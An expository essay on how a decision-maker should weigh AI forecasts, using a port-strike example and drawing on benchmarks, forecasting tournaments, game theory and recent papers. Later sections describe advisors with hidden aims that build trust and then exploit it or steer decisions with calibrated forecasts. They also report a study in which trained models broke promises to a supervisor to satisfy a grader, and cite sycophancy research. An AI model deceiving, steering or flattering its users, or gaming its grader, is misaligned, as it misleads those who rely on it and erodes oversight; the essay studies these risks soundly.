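*Regret* is the amount by which the principal's total score is worse than the best advisor's. With ten advisors it can never exceed 1.15, so after 1,000 questions the principal's average score is at most 0.00115 worse than the best advisor's, even though the principal didn't know at the start which advisor would be best. This limit holds whether or not the advisors are honest, independent or consistent, and whether or not the future resembles the past.

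The proof uses the weights before rescaling. If each weight starts at 1/K, their sum can never fall below the best advisor's own weight, which is e^(−2 × its total score)/K. Vovk and Zhdanov show that the principal can always choose a forecast whose error on the next question, whatever the outcome, is at most half the resulting fall in the logarithm of the sum. The principal's total score therefore can't exceed the best advisor's by more than (ln K)/2. They also prove that no method can guarantee a smaller limit for every number of advisors. When they tested their method on 10,087 tennis matches, with four bookmakers as the advisors, its total score stayed close to the best bookmaker's.

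The guarantee is relative to the advisors' scores, so if all ten do no better than saying 50%, the principal's score may also be about 0.25. It also doesn't cover any single question, because the entire permitted regret could fall on the one dispute with ruinous stakes. For a principal with two advisors and one question, the limit of 0.35 is too loose to be useful.

### From past questions to the next one

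Every method that learns from a record assumes that the next case resembles the old ones in some way. Even when nothing has changed, a record may be too short to include a rare disaster. If an advisor is wrong with probability f each time, the probability that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so after 100 cases without an error, an error rate of about 3% is still consistent with the record at the usual 95% level.

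Suppose the advisor has declared 100 ports safe and none has closed. The closure rate for such ports could still plausibly be as high as 3%, a risk that is unimportant for the importer's usual cargo. But if a closure would destroy goods worth $10 million, rerouting for $40,000 is worthwhile whenever the probability of closure is above 0.4%. Ruling out a rate above 0.4% would take a record of about 750 ports declared safe with no closures. After 100 ports with no closures, Dawid's formula gives an estimate of 1/102, or about 1%, but at such low rates the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

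A different problem arises when an advisor forecasts new kinds of question, and a longer record on the old kinds doesn't solve it. Forecasting platforms favour topics that interest competitive forecasters, and a benchmark can include only questions that resolve before the evaluation ends. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that success on such benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that language models' forecasting ability depends on what people ask them. An advisor's average over thousands of questions about elections and share prices may therefore be a poor guide to its forecasts about strikes.

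Developers also replace AI systems. At 50 resolved questions a week, collecting 1,760 takes about eight months, and the developer may have released a new model by then. The importer can use the old version's record as a reference class for the new one, but should give it a smaller k. Changes to the rest of the system matter too. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a failed attempt to reproduce an earlier AI forecaster, which relied on a news search service that was no longer available.

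Forecasts that a system made before the outcomes were known deserve more weight than a *backtest*, which asks a new version of the system old questions. The new version may have learned the answers in training, and developers' stated cutoff dates aren't always accurate. Search engines set to show only older pages also let later information through. Even the choice of questions can give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of asking, in 2025, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an answer already known in 2025 could only be no. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had this kind of flaw.

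### What the importer can check in advance

The importer can test whether the advisor's forecasts are coherent before the outcomes are known. If the advisor puts the chance of a closure at 70%, it should put the chance that the port stays open at 30%. The chance of a closure by the end of February can't be higher than the chance by the end of March. If the advisor gives an 80% chance that the union votes to strike and a 90% chance of a closure if the union does, it should put the chance of a closure at 72% or more (0.8 × 0.9).

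Incoherent forecasts can always be revised to score better, whatever happens. Suppose the advisor, asked separately, says 70% for a closure and 40% for no closure. Changing these to 65% and 35% lowers the sum of the two Brier scores from 0.25 to 0.245 if the port closes, and from 0.85 to 0.845 if it doesn't. *Probability Contracts* (2026) cites the general theorem behind this as a classical reason to want coherent forecasts. But the guaranteed gain here is tiny, and the importer can't learn from coherence alone whether 65% is anywhere near the right answer.

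Paleka, Sudhir and their co-authors tested whether coherence predicts accuracy. They measured incoherence by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. Across language model forecasters from 2024, incoherence about conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting platforms, and at 0.71 on questions written from news articles. But for a simpler check, whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 respectively. The researchers tested only a few forecasters and acknowledge that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which explains part of the relationship.

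A forecaster can also be coherent but useless, since someone who always says 50% passes the negation check and several others. When the researchers corrected a model's forecasts to make them more coherent, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. Yuan and colleagues found that a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 was still incoherent, and that moving its forecasts to the nearest coherent set improved its Brier score by only 2.8%. Reconciling the forecasts with a language model that had no special training also removed the contradictions, but made the score 4% worse. A model trained to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them improved the score by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% when the reasoning was left out.

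An importer who finds a contradiction in the advisor's forecasts should ask the advisor to explain it before adjusting any numbers. If the advisor gives a 70% chance of a closure but a 72% chance of a strike vote followed by a closure, the two forecasts may be based on different facts, and the importer can ask for a new forecast that uses both sets of facts.

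## How good are AI forecasters, and on which questions?

The best public evidence comes from two series of tests, ForecastBench and the tournaments on Metaculus. Their questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have read the answers in training or found them online. In both, the best AI systems now do about as well as skilled human forecasters.

### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. A program generates half of them from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and the like. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the market price of each of these questions as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due.

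Forecasters who enter at different times answer different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, Dominus explains, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's own, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one round of questions. On the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, their median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, had an adjusted score of −0.0220.

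In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. AI systems had caught up on the database questions in May, and Cassi's system now also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. "Parity" means that the test found no reliable difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind that the institute also named.

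Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work and update as a team. The objection is fair, because the AI systems have matched individuals working under those conditions, not a superforecasting team at its best. Its complaint that the human scores are two years old seems weaker, because the comparison uses the margin by which each side beat the market, and the same margin is harder to achieve now if AI traders have made prices more accurate since 2024. The small number of human answers is a bigger problem. With only 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters' true advantage over the market could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the observed figure. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

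### Bots against professionals

Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots, which are AI systems that Metaculus and outside developers enter. Its head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened, on a logarithmic scale where zero is a tie. The bots typically score −20, which is like giving 57% to an outcome that the professionals gave 70%. The table combines the scores from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* with the summer result that Wilson reports. The last interval is an estimate from his p-value of 0.935.

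| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The professionals have finished ahead of the AIs every time, but their lead nearly disappeared between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The summer result does not rule out a real AI deficit of six points, but that is like giving 66% instead of 70%, which would rarely change a decision about cargo.

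Individual professionals still forecast a little better than individual bots. In the summer, the best bot came fifth, behind four of the ten professionals and ahead of the other six. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. These rankings are more relevant than the team score to an importer who consults a single system.

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. The site's forecasters then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, according to Alexander. On 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot was in first place and five of the top ten were bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings and compares them to exhibition results rather than a strict test. De Neufville works with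 Preseen, so his caution goes against his own interest. Fifty questions are too few to separate forecasters of similar skill, and the Preseen bot that came third in spring had fallen to about fortieth by early summer.

Specialised systems achieved these results. In the spring Cup, Metaculus entered a bot that was just a Claude model with a news search. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*, it came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but most of those it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised ones. An importer who reads that "AI" has matched the professionals should check whether their own advisor is one of the systems that did.

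### Most principals aren't professionals

Whether the bots are slightly better or slightly worse than the professionals matters to people who could hire a professional, but the importer would otherwise rely on their own estimate of 20%. Metaculus chose its professionals for their forecasting records, and superforecasters are the best of thousands of volunteers. A system that performs at their level should therefore forecast better than nearly everyone who consults it, at least on public questions like those in the tests.

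Alexander quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that most of the remaining error comes from events nobody could predict, so people are already near the limit of what can be forecast. Results through the summer of 2026 are consistent with this, since the bots have matched trained people but not surpassed them. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, the importer loses little, because an advisor at that limit still forecasts much better than the importer.

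### When the market does the work

Testing forecasters on future events avoids leaked answers, which Paleka and colleagues identified as a major flaw in tests on past questions. For someone updating on an AI's forecast, the most important remaining weakness is that a system can score well on ForecastBench's market questions by staying close to the market price it was given.

Dominus measured how much seeing the price improves forecasts. ForecastBench runs its baseline models, which lack the specialised systems' tools, with and without the price. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by simply repeating the price. Superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so both seem to have added something beyond the price.

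In a Financial Times test described by Good Judgment, an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions about as well as the market did. For one meeting, the system explained that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". This was a sensible method, and the forecast would have helped a client who had not seen the market price, but it would have added almost nothing for one who had.

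If there is no prediction market on the port dispute, the advisor has no market price to start from, and its record on market questions may overstate its accuracy here. The importer would want the advisor's record on questions without a market price. ForecastBench's database questions have no market price, but they mostly test looking up past figures and extending them, which is not much like judging whether a union will back down.

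The choice of questions also limits what we can infer from a good score. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the outcome is nearly settled before anyone forecasts it. Good Judgment points out that some of the others, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could just as well have come from a database. Its clients' questions involve new situations and little data. The port dispute falls in between, because strikes are common enough to have a base rate, but the facts that will decide this one may never have been published.

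### Improving on a forecast one already has

An importer who does have a market price, or a forecast from an insurer, needs to know whether the AI system would improve on it. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) distinguishes two ways it might. A model has a *replacement advantage* if it is more accurate than the existing forecast. It has *combination value* if some mixture of the two is more accurate than the existing forecast alone, which can be true even when the model is less accurate by itself.

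Let g be the existing forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome. The best weight on the model is the one that minimises the squared error of the mixture g + w(f − g):

w = −[mean of (f − g)(g − y)] / [mean of (f − g)²]

The mixture then improves the Brier score by

[mean of (f − g)(g − y)]² / [mean of (f − g)²]

Suppose a market gives 50% to each of 100 disputes, and half of them end in a closure. A model gives 90% to fifty of the disputes, of which 30 end in a closure, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 20 do. The model is badly overconfident and scores 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the market. But closures are more common in the group it rated higher, so its forecasts still contain useful information. The formula gives the model a weight of 0.04/0.16, or a quarter. The resulting mixture gives 60% and 40%, which match the closure rates in the two groups, and scores 0.24, slightly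 better than the market.

Tiwari and colleagues tested four language models on 4,974 questions that already had forecasts from markets, crowds or statistical models. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, after those had been corrected for their usual errors. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones still improved on the existing forecasts' score by 3.35%. The method learned separate weights for each source of existing forecasts, and pulled them towards an overall set when a source had few resolved questions. The models changed the forecast most where the market was thin or the crowd was small, presumably because such forecasts leave out more information.

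These were fairly small open models that could not search for news, so a current specialised system might add more. The questions were also about past events. Tiwari and colleagues left at least 31 days between the end of each model's training data and the forecast date, but acknowledge that this can't rule out leaks.

Their most useful result for the importer is that the models' combination value fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072, when the models saw the existing forecast before giving their own. The importer has good reason to tell the advisor every fact they know, including the foreman's remark, but should withhold the market price and their own 20% estimate until the advisor has answered.

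### What would happen if

A decision often depends on a *conditional forecast*, the chance of one event if another happens. Suppose the importer's trade association could ask the government to appoint a mediator. The importer would want to know how likely a closure is if the government appoints one. AI systems readily give such forecasts, but researchers have tested their accuracy far less than that of unconditional forecasts.

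About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the questions. The experts Alexander interviewed expected the systems to improve gradually and thought they were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The experts would not guess whether the systems were better than an average intelligent person. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a clearer answer.

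Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the importer's question, because governments tend to appoint mediators in the worst disputes, as in this invented record.

| | Mediator appointed | No mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter disputes | 12 of 30 closed a port | 6 of 10 closed a port |
| Mild disputes | 1 of 10 closed a port | 10 of 50 closed a port |
| All disputes | 13 of 40 (33%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

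A calibrated advisor who knew only whether the government had appointed a mediator would give a 33% chance of a closure if it had and 27% if it had not. Mediators lowered the closure rate in both kinds of dispute, but the importer might conclude from these forecasts that mediation makes closures more likely. Assuming mediators worked as well as they did in this record, 22% of disputes would end in a closure if every dispute had a mediator, and 36% would if none did. The association needs this second comparison, which is a *causal forecast*.

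The table also suggests a way to get one. The importer can ask for separate conditional forecasts for bitter and mild disputes, then average them, weighting each by how common that kind of dispute is. Real disputes differ in many more ways, and ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but an AI system could do so for a modest fee. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method corrects only for the factors that someone thought to include.

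Causal forecasts are hard to grade because the same dispute never happens both with and without a mediator. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see the range of outcomes and the effect of the change. They can then compare how well AI systems answer ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the same games. This should show whether a system's forecasts treat correlation as causation, but it can't show whether the system can predict a mediator's effect on a dock strike.

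### The Millennium Prize forecast

Forecasts about AI itself have a poor record. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By early December, AI-assisted work had produced solutions to several of the seven, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

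Alexander gives neither a source nor the exact wording for the 5%, and the wording matters. In late summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked a panel when AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, Tetlock and Karger (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The September result clearly counts. Metaculus' stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, which can take years. Its small group of forecasters had a median of December 2035. If the 5% was for AI winning a prize in 2026, it may turn out to be a good forecast. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify only through a disputed loophole, and the prizes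 were still unclaimed in early December, according to Daily Baltic.

If the question was the broad one, the forecasters missed, but events with a calibrated forecast of 5% still happen one time in twenty. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10% chance that these forecasters were badly biased about AI, so that events they put at 5% happen 30% of the time. One such miss is six times as likely if the forecasters are biased, so it should raise the probability of bias to 40%. But Alexander chose this example because it was striking. If he had picked it from 20 independent forecasts of 5%, at least one miss would have been likely even without bias, and the probability of bias should rise only to about 15%.

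The forecasters may also have reasoned well from what they could know. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, according to which the company began its attempt on 1 September because of rumours that others had solved two of the problems and a sharp improvement in an unreleased model. The agents finished about 88 hours later. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known in early summer how good that model would be. An advisor that relies on public sources will have the same difficulty whenever the decisive facts are private, such as those known only to a union's negotiating committee.

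The evidence for a real bias comes from the other misses. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would do so by the end of 2027. He also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower than his, but AI had reached 94% by September.

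One reason for his errors was that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast a value halfway between the slower and faster trends, which was bound to be wrong whichever one continued. One surprise about the speed of progress could therefore have caused most of the misses, so a long list of them is weaker evidence of bias than it looks.

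Forecasters of AI progress did not all err in the same direction. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills, but fairly close on most other tests. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. All these forecasters followed AI closely, so for questions about AI progress, a principal might do better to consult specialists than general forecasters, even those with good records on elections and wars.

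This exception is easy to stretch too far. Two AI forecasters gave Alexander probabilities of 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement supports. He set these forecasts aside because he thought such systems were not good at this kind of question, and noted that AI experts had previously beaten superforecasters on AI. But the superforecasters' errors were mostly about how fast the technology would improve, while a treaty depends on diplomacy. He also admitted that he had rejected the AI forecasters the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his views. The importer can guard against this temptation by deciding whether the advisor is competent to forecast strikes before seeing its forecast for this one.

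## What if the advisor has aims of its own or its forecast changes the outcome?

So far the advisor's errors have been honest, but the company behind it might also sell space on the alternative shipping route. A forecast that the port will close would then bring the company business whether or not the port closed.

Suppose an advisor answers only yes or no and is right 90% of the time, both when a closure is coming and when one isn't. A "yes" is then nine times as likely before a closure as otherwise, so it raises the importer's probability of a closure from 20% to 69%. If the importer suspects there is a 10% chance that the advisor says "yes" whatever the evidence, the probability of a "yes" becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 before a closure and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 otherwise. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 4.8, and a "yes" raises the importer's probability to only 54.5%.

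Greater skill helps little when the importer doubts the advisor's honesty. If the advisor is right 99.9% of the time when honest, a "yes" raises the importer's confidence to 99.6% if they are sure it is honest, but only to 71% with the 10% doubt.

### Why ability cannot make up for doubt

Let a be the advisor's accuracy when it is honest, and d the chance that it says "yes" regardless. Then

likelihood ratio = [d + (1 − d)a]/[d + (1 − d)(1 − a)]

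The numerator is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the denominator is at least d. The ratio therefore never exceeds 1/d, however capable the advisor is. The table gives the importer's credence after a "yes", starting from a prior of 20%.

| Chance of a "yes" regardless | 90% accurate when honest | 99% accurate | 99.9% accurate | Never wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 96% | 99.6% | 100% |
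| 1% | 67% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| 10% | 54.5% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| 30% | 39% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

How much this matters depends on how sure someone must be before acting. The importer needs only a 40% probability to reroute, so they could act on a "yes" from a superb advisor even with a 37% chance that it was a sales pitch. Someone who had to be 99% sure could tolerate only about a 0.25% chance of a sales pitch. Asking the same advisor again doesn't help, because an advisor that says "yes" regardless of the truth will say it again.

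A "no" is as informative as it would be from an advisor known to be honest, because an advisor that always says "yes" would never give that answer. At 90% accuracy, a "no" lowers the importer's estimate from 20% to 3%.

Possible dishonesty can weaken a numerical forecast more than a yes-or-no answer. Given the record of 1,000 disputes, a forecast of 70% raised the importer's estimate from 20% to 70%. If there is a 10% chance that the advisor now says 70% regardless of the facts, the estimate should rise only to 44%. An honest advisor says 70% in a tenth of disputes, so hearing that number raises the probability that the advisor is dishonest from 10% to 53%. The importer's estimate would be higher than 44% if a dishonest advisor varied its numbers.

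### Talk that costs nothing

An advisor whose interests differ only slightly from the importer's can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed communication between a better-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. Economists call such communication *cheap talk* when messages are free to send and the receiver can't verify them. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

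Suppose the importer can divert any share of the cargo and wants that share to equal the probability of a closure. The advisor always prefers a share ten percentage points higher. Each party's loss grows with the square of the difference between the share diverted and the share it prefers. Before hearing the advisor, the importer considers every probability from 0% to 100% equally likely to be correct.

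The importer can't take exact numbers at face value. An advisor who thought the right figure was 50% would say 60%, an importer who expected this would subtract ten points, and the advisor would then say 70%. The advisor can still credibly report whether its estimate is "low", meaning below 30%, or "high", meaning above it. The importer diverts 15% of the cargo after "low" and 65% after "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. An advisor whose estimate is exactly 30% wants 40% of the cargo diverted, which is 25 points from both shares, so it has no reason to prefer either message. An advisor does better with "low" if its estimate is below 30% and with "high" if it is above.

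If the advisor wanted only five extra points, three intervals would be possible. If it wanted 25 or more, it could convey nothing. Sobel and Crawford prove more generally that, under certain assumptions, communication is more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike. In the extreme case, the company behind the advisor earns a commission whenever the importer reroutes and doesn't care about closures at all. Its advisor would always say whatever would persuade the importer, so the importer should ignore what it says.

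### Trust earned on small matters

An advisor with hidden aims may have reason to build a good record, so a good record doesn't rule out such aims. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other party becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then gains by exploiting that reputation.

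Suppose the company behind the advisor earns 5% of whatever the importer spends on rerouting. Misleading the importer about a $400 parcel would earn the company $20 but might lose it the chance to earn $2,000 on the spring cargo, so it does better to be accurate about parcels.

The value of the record depends on how long a dishonest advisor would wait before misleading the importer. Suppose honest advisors are never wrong about parcels, and the importer starts with a 10% suspicion that the advisor is dishonest. If a dishonest advisor would mislead them about one parcel in ten, 20 accurate forecasts reduce the suspicion to 1.3% and raise the cap on the likelihood ratio from 10 to about 75. But if a dishonest advisor would wait for the big cargo, the suspicion stays at 10% after any number of parcels, even though a longer record makes it less likely that the advisor was accurate by luck.

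Sobel's theory also explains why long relationships can work without binding contracts. An advisor that expects years of valuable business has a reason to stay reliable, at least until it can gain more by misleading the client on one decision than it would from all the later business. When judging the advisor's record, the importer should therefore give most weight to past forecasts where the advisor had as much to gain by misleading the importer as it does now.

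### Calibrated forecasts that steer the decision

An advisor can steer the person it advises without stating a wrong probability. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report the full result of every investigation but can choose what to investigate. If investigations always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants.

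Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge correctly puts the chance of guilt at 50% for each of these 60 people and convicts them all. She knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Bayes' theorem requires her credences in guilt to average 30% across all defendants, but it doesn't otherwise restrict how the prosecutor can spread them.

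The company selling the alternative route could do the same. It could build an advisor that chooses its sources and when to stop searching so that its forecast always ends at either 0% or 40%. Starting from 20%, the forecast would reach each half the time. At 40% the importer is just willing to reroute, so the company makes a sale in half of all disputes, although only a fifth of disputes close the port. The importer's expected cost is $20,000, the same as without advice, while perfect forecasts would have reduced it to $8,000. Yet this advisor is perfectly calibrated and has a better Brier score than the importer, 0.12 against 0.16.

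This strategy depends on the company knowing the importer's threshold. If the company thought the importer needed 60%, its advisor would say 60% a third of the time, and each of those forecasts would save the importer an expected $20,000. The importer should therefore ask for the probability without revealing what they would do at 40%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't hide or distort a result once it is known. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* combines their model with the kind of doubt in the table above. In one example, a central bank issues its official report with some probability, and otherwise publishes whatever the country's leader wants. A firm must decide how much to invest without knowing whether the report it read is the official one.

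### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the event it is about, even if the forecaster cares only about accuracy. Suppose every shipper follows one public forecast of the chance that the port will close. If the forecast is below 50%, the shippers keep using the port. The owners would then lose a lot of trade in a strike, so they usually settle, and the port closes in 20% of such disputes. If the forecast is 50% or more, the shippers go elsewhere, the owners have less reason to settle, and the port closes in 70% of disputes.

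Forecasts of 20% and 70% are both self-confirming here, since either would be calibrated if the forecaster published it. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the 70% forecast, so a forecaster who wants a good score publishes 20%. That is also good for the port. But if a high forecast led to closures 90% of the time, publishing 90% would have an expected score of 0.09, and the forecaster would do best by making a closure very likely. The self-confirming forecast that leaves the least doubt about the outcome gets the best expected score, whether or not anyone wants that outcome.

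*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts the probability of a bank run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-confirming, meaning that publishing any one of them makes it accurate. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% do equally well and both beat 60%, so the AI has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast to the 90% forecast, which causes a panic. More generally, when several forecasts are self-confirming, scoring rules that normally reward honesty give the best expected score to either the highest or the lowest.

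When a forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring forecast may be dishonest. Suppose the chance of a closure is 20% plus half the published forecast. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 40%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). A forecaster who says 0% reduces the chance to 20% and expects a better score, 0.20, despite knowing the forecast is 20 points too low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it is 0% or 100%.

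For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed score can make the error as small as one likes, provided the forecast's influence is limited. But the reward for accuracy must vary enormously, perhaps from a few cents near one half to millions of dollars near two thirds. With three or more outcomes, no score can do this. A better solution is to train the forecaster to match the outcomes of its previous forecast, without crediting it for having influenced them. In the port example, a forecaster that started at 30% would settle at 20%, and one that started at 60% would settle at 70%. Either forecast would be honest, and the forecaster wouldn't have chosen between them to improve its score.

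A private forecast for one importer has no noticeable effect on the chance of a strike, but the same system might affect it by advising thousands of shippers. If the system has already given them all a 70% forecast of a strike, the importer should believe 70%, even if a 20% forecast would have been just as accurate had they all received that instead.

### Models trained to satisfy a grader

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what it expects the grader to reward, rather than what its developers or users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training.

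The two kinds of model normally behave alike, because graders mostly reward what developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents in which what the grader rewarded differed from what the developers wanted. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only with a certain editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

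The trend was similar for harmless matters of coding style. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leaders or an invented European law, while their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

Højmark and colleagues tested no forecasts, and their evidence comes from a single training run of an older model and mostly from short programming tasks. When forecasts are graded by Brier score on questions that resolve, a tendency to satisfy the grader may do little harm, since the usual way to score well is to be accurate. The tendency is more worrying when another model or a person grades the explanation, because a persuasive case for 70% might score as well as a correct one. It is also more worrying for questions that nobody will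 be able to score for decades, and for public forecasts, where a forecaster may score well by influencing the outcome.

### Answers that lean towards the user

*Sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users too readily, is a more familiar problem. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 200 questions, then pressed a particular answer on them three times. The results below show how often the models had accepted that answer by the end, excluding conversations in which a model had agreed with it from the start.

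| Type of question | Accepted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Well-established facts | 1.3% |
| Puzzles where one clue refutes the answer | 6.4% |
| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Puzzles where refuting the answer takes many clues | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Models conceded mainly when they couldn't check the claim. On the hard puzzles, they did so in 3.5% of conversations about problems they could reliably solve and 35.5% of those about problems they couldn't. When the researchers gave two of the models the maximum time to reason, neither conceded on any puzzle.

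Forecasts might be vulnerable because they are hard to check before the event, but none of the questions tested this by asking for the probability of a future event. In the closest category, quantities that nobody can know, the average rate of accepting the user's figure was low, but the models differed widely. Two never accepted it, while another did so 35.6% of the time.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' stated probabilities changed on three tasks, including forecasting how a conversation would end. It compared a neutral question with versions that attributed the same opinion to a third person or to the user. All the models moved further towards the opinion when it was the user's. The total shift in log-odds averaged 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 for a very small Llama model. If the importer said they expected the port to stay open, shifts of those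 sizes would turn an honest 70% forecast of closure into 67% or 42%. The models were small or older, so these results are weak evidence about specialised forecasters.

It is sometimes reasonable for an advisor to move its forecast towards the user's opinion, because an importer's opinion can be evidence about the port. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often shifted towards an asserted answer whether or not the user claimed to believe it. It concludes that the problem is due more to giving unsupported claims too much weight than to a tendency to agree with the user. Either way, the forecast the importer hears already contains some of their own opinion.

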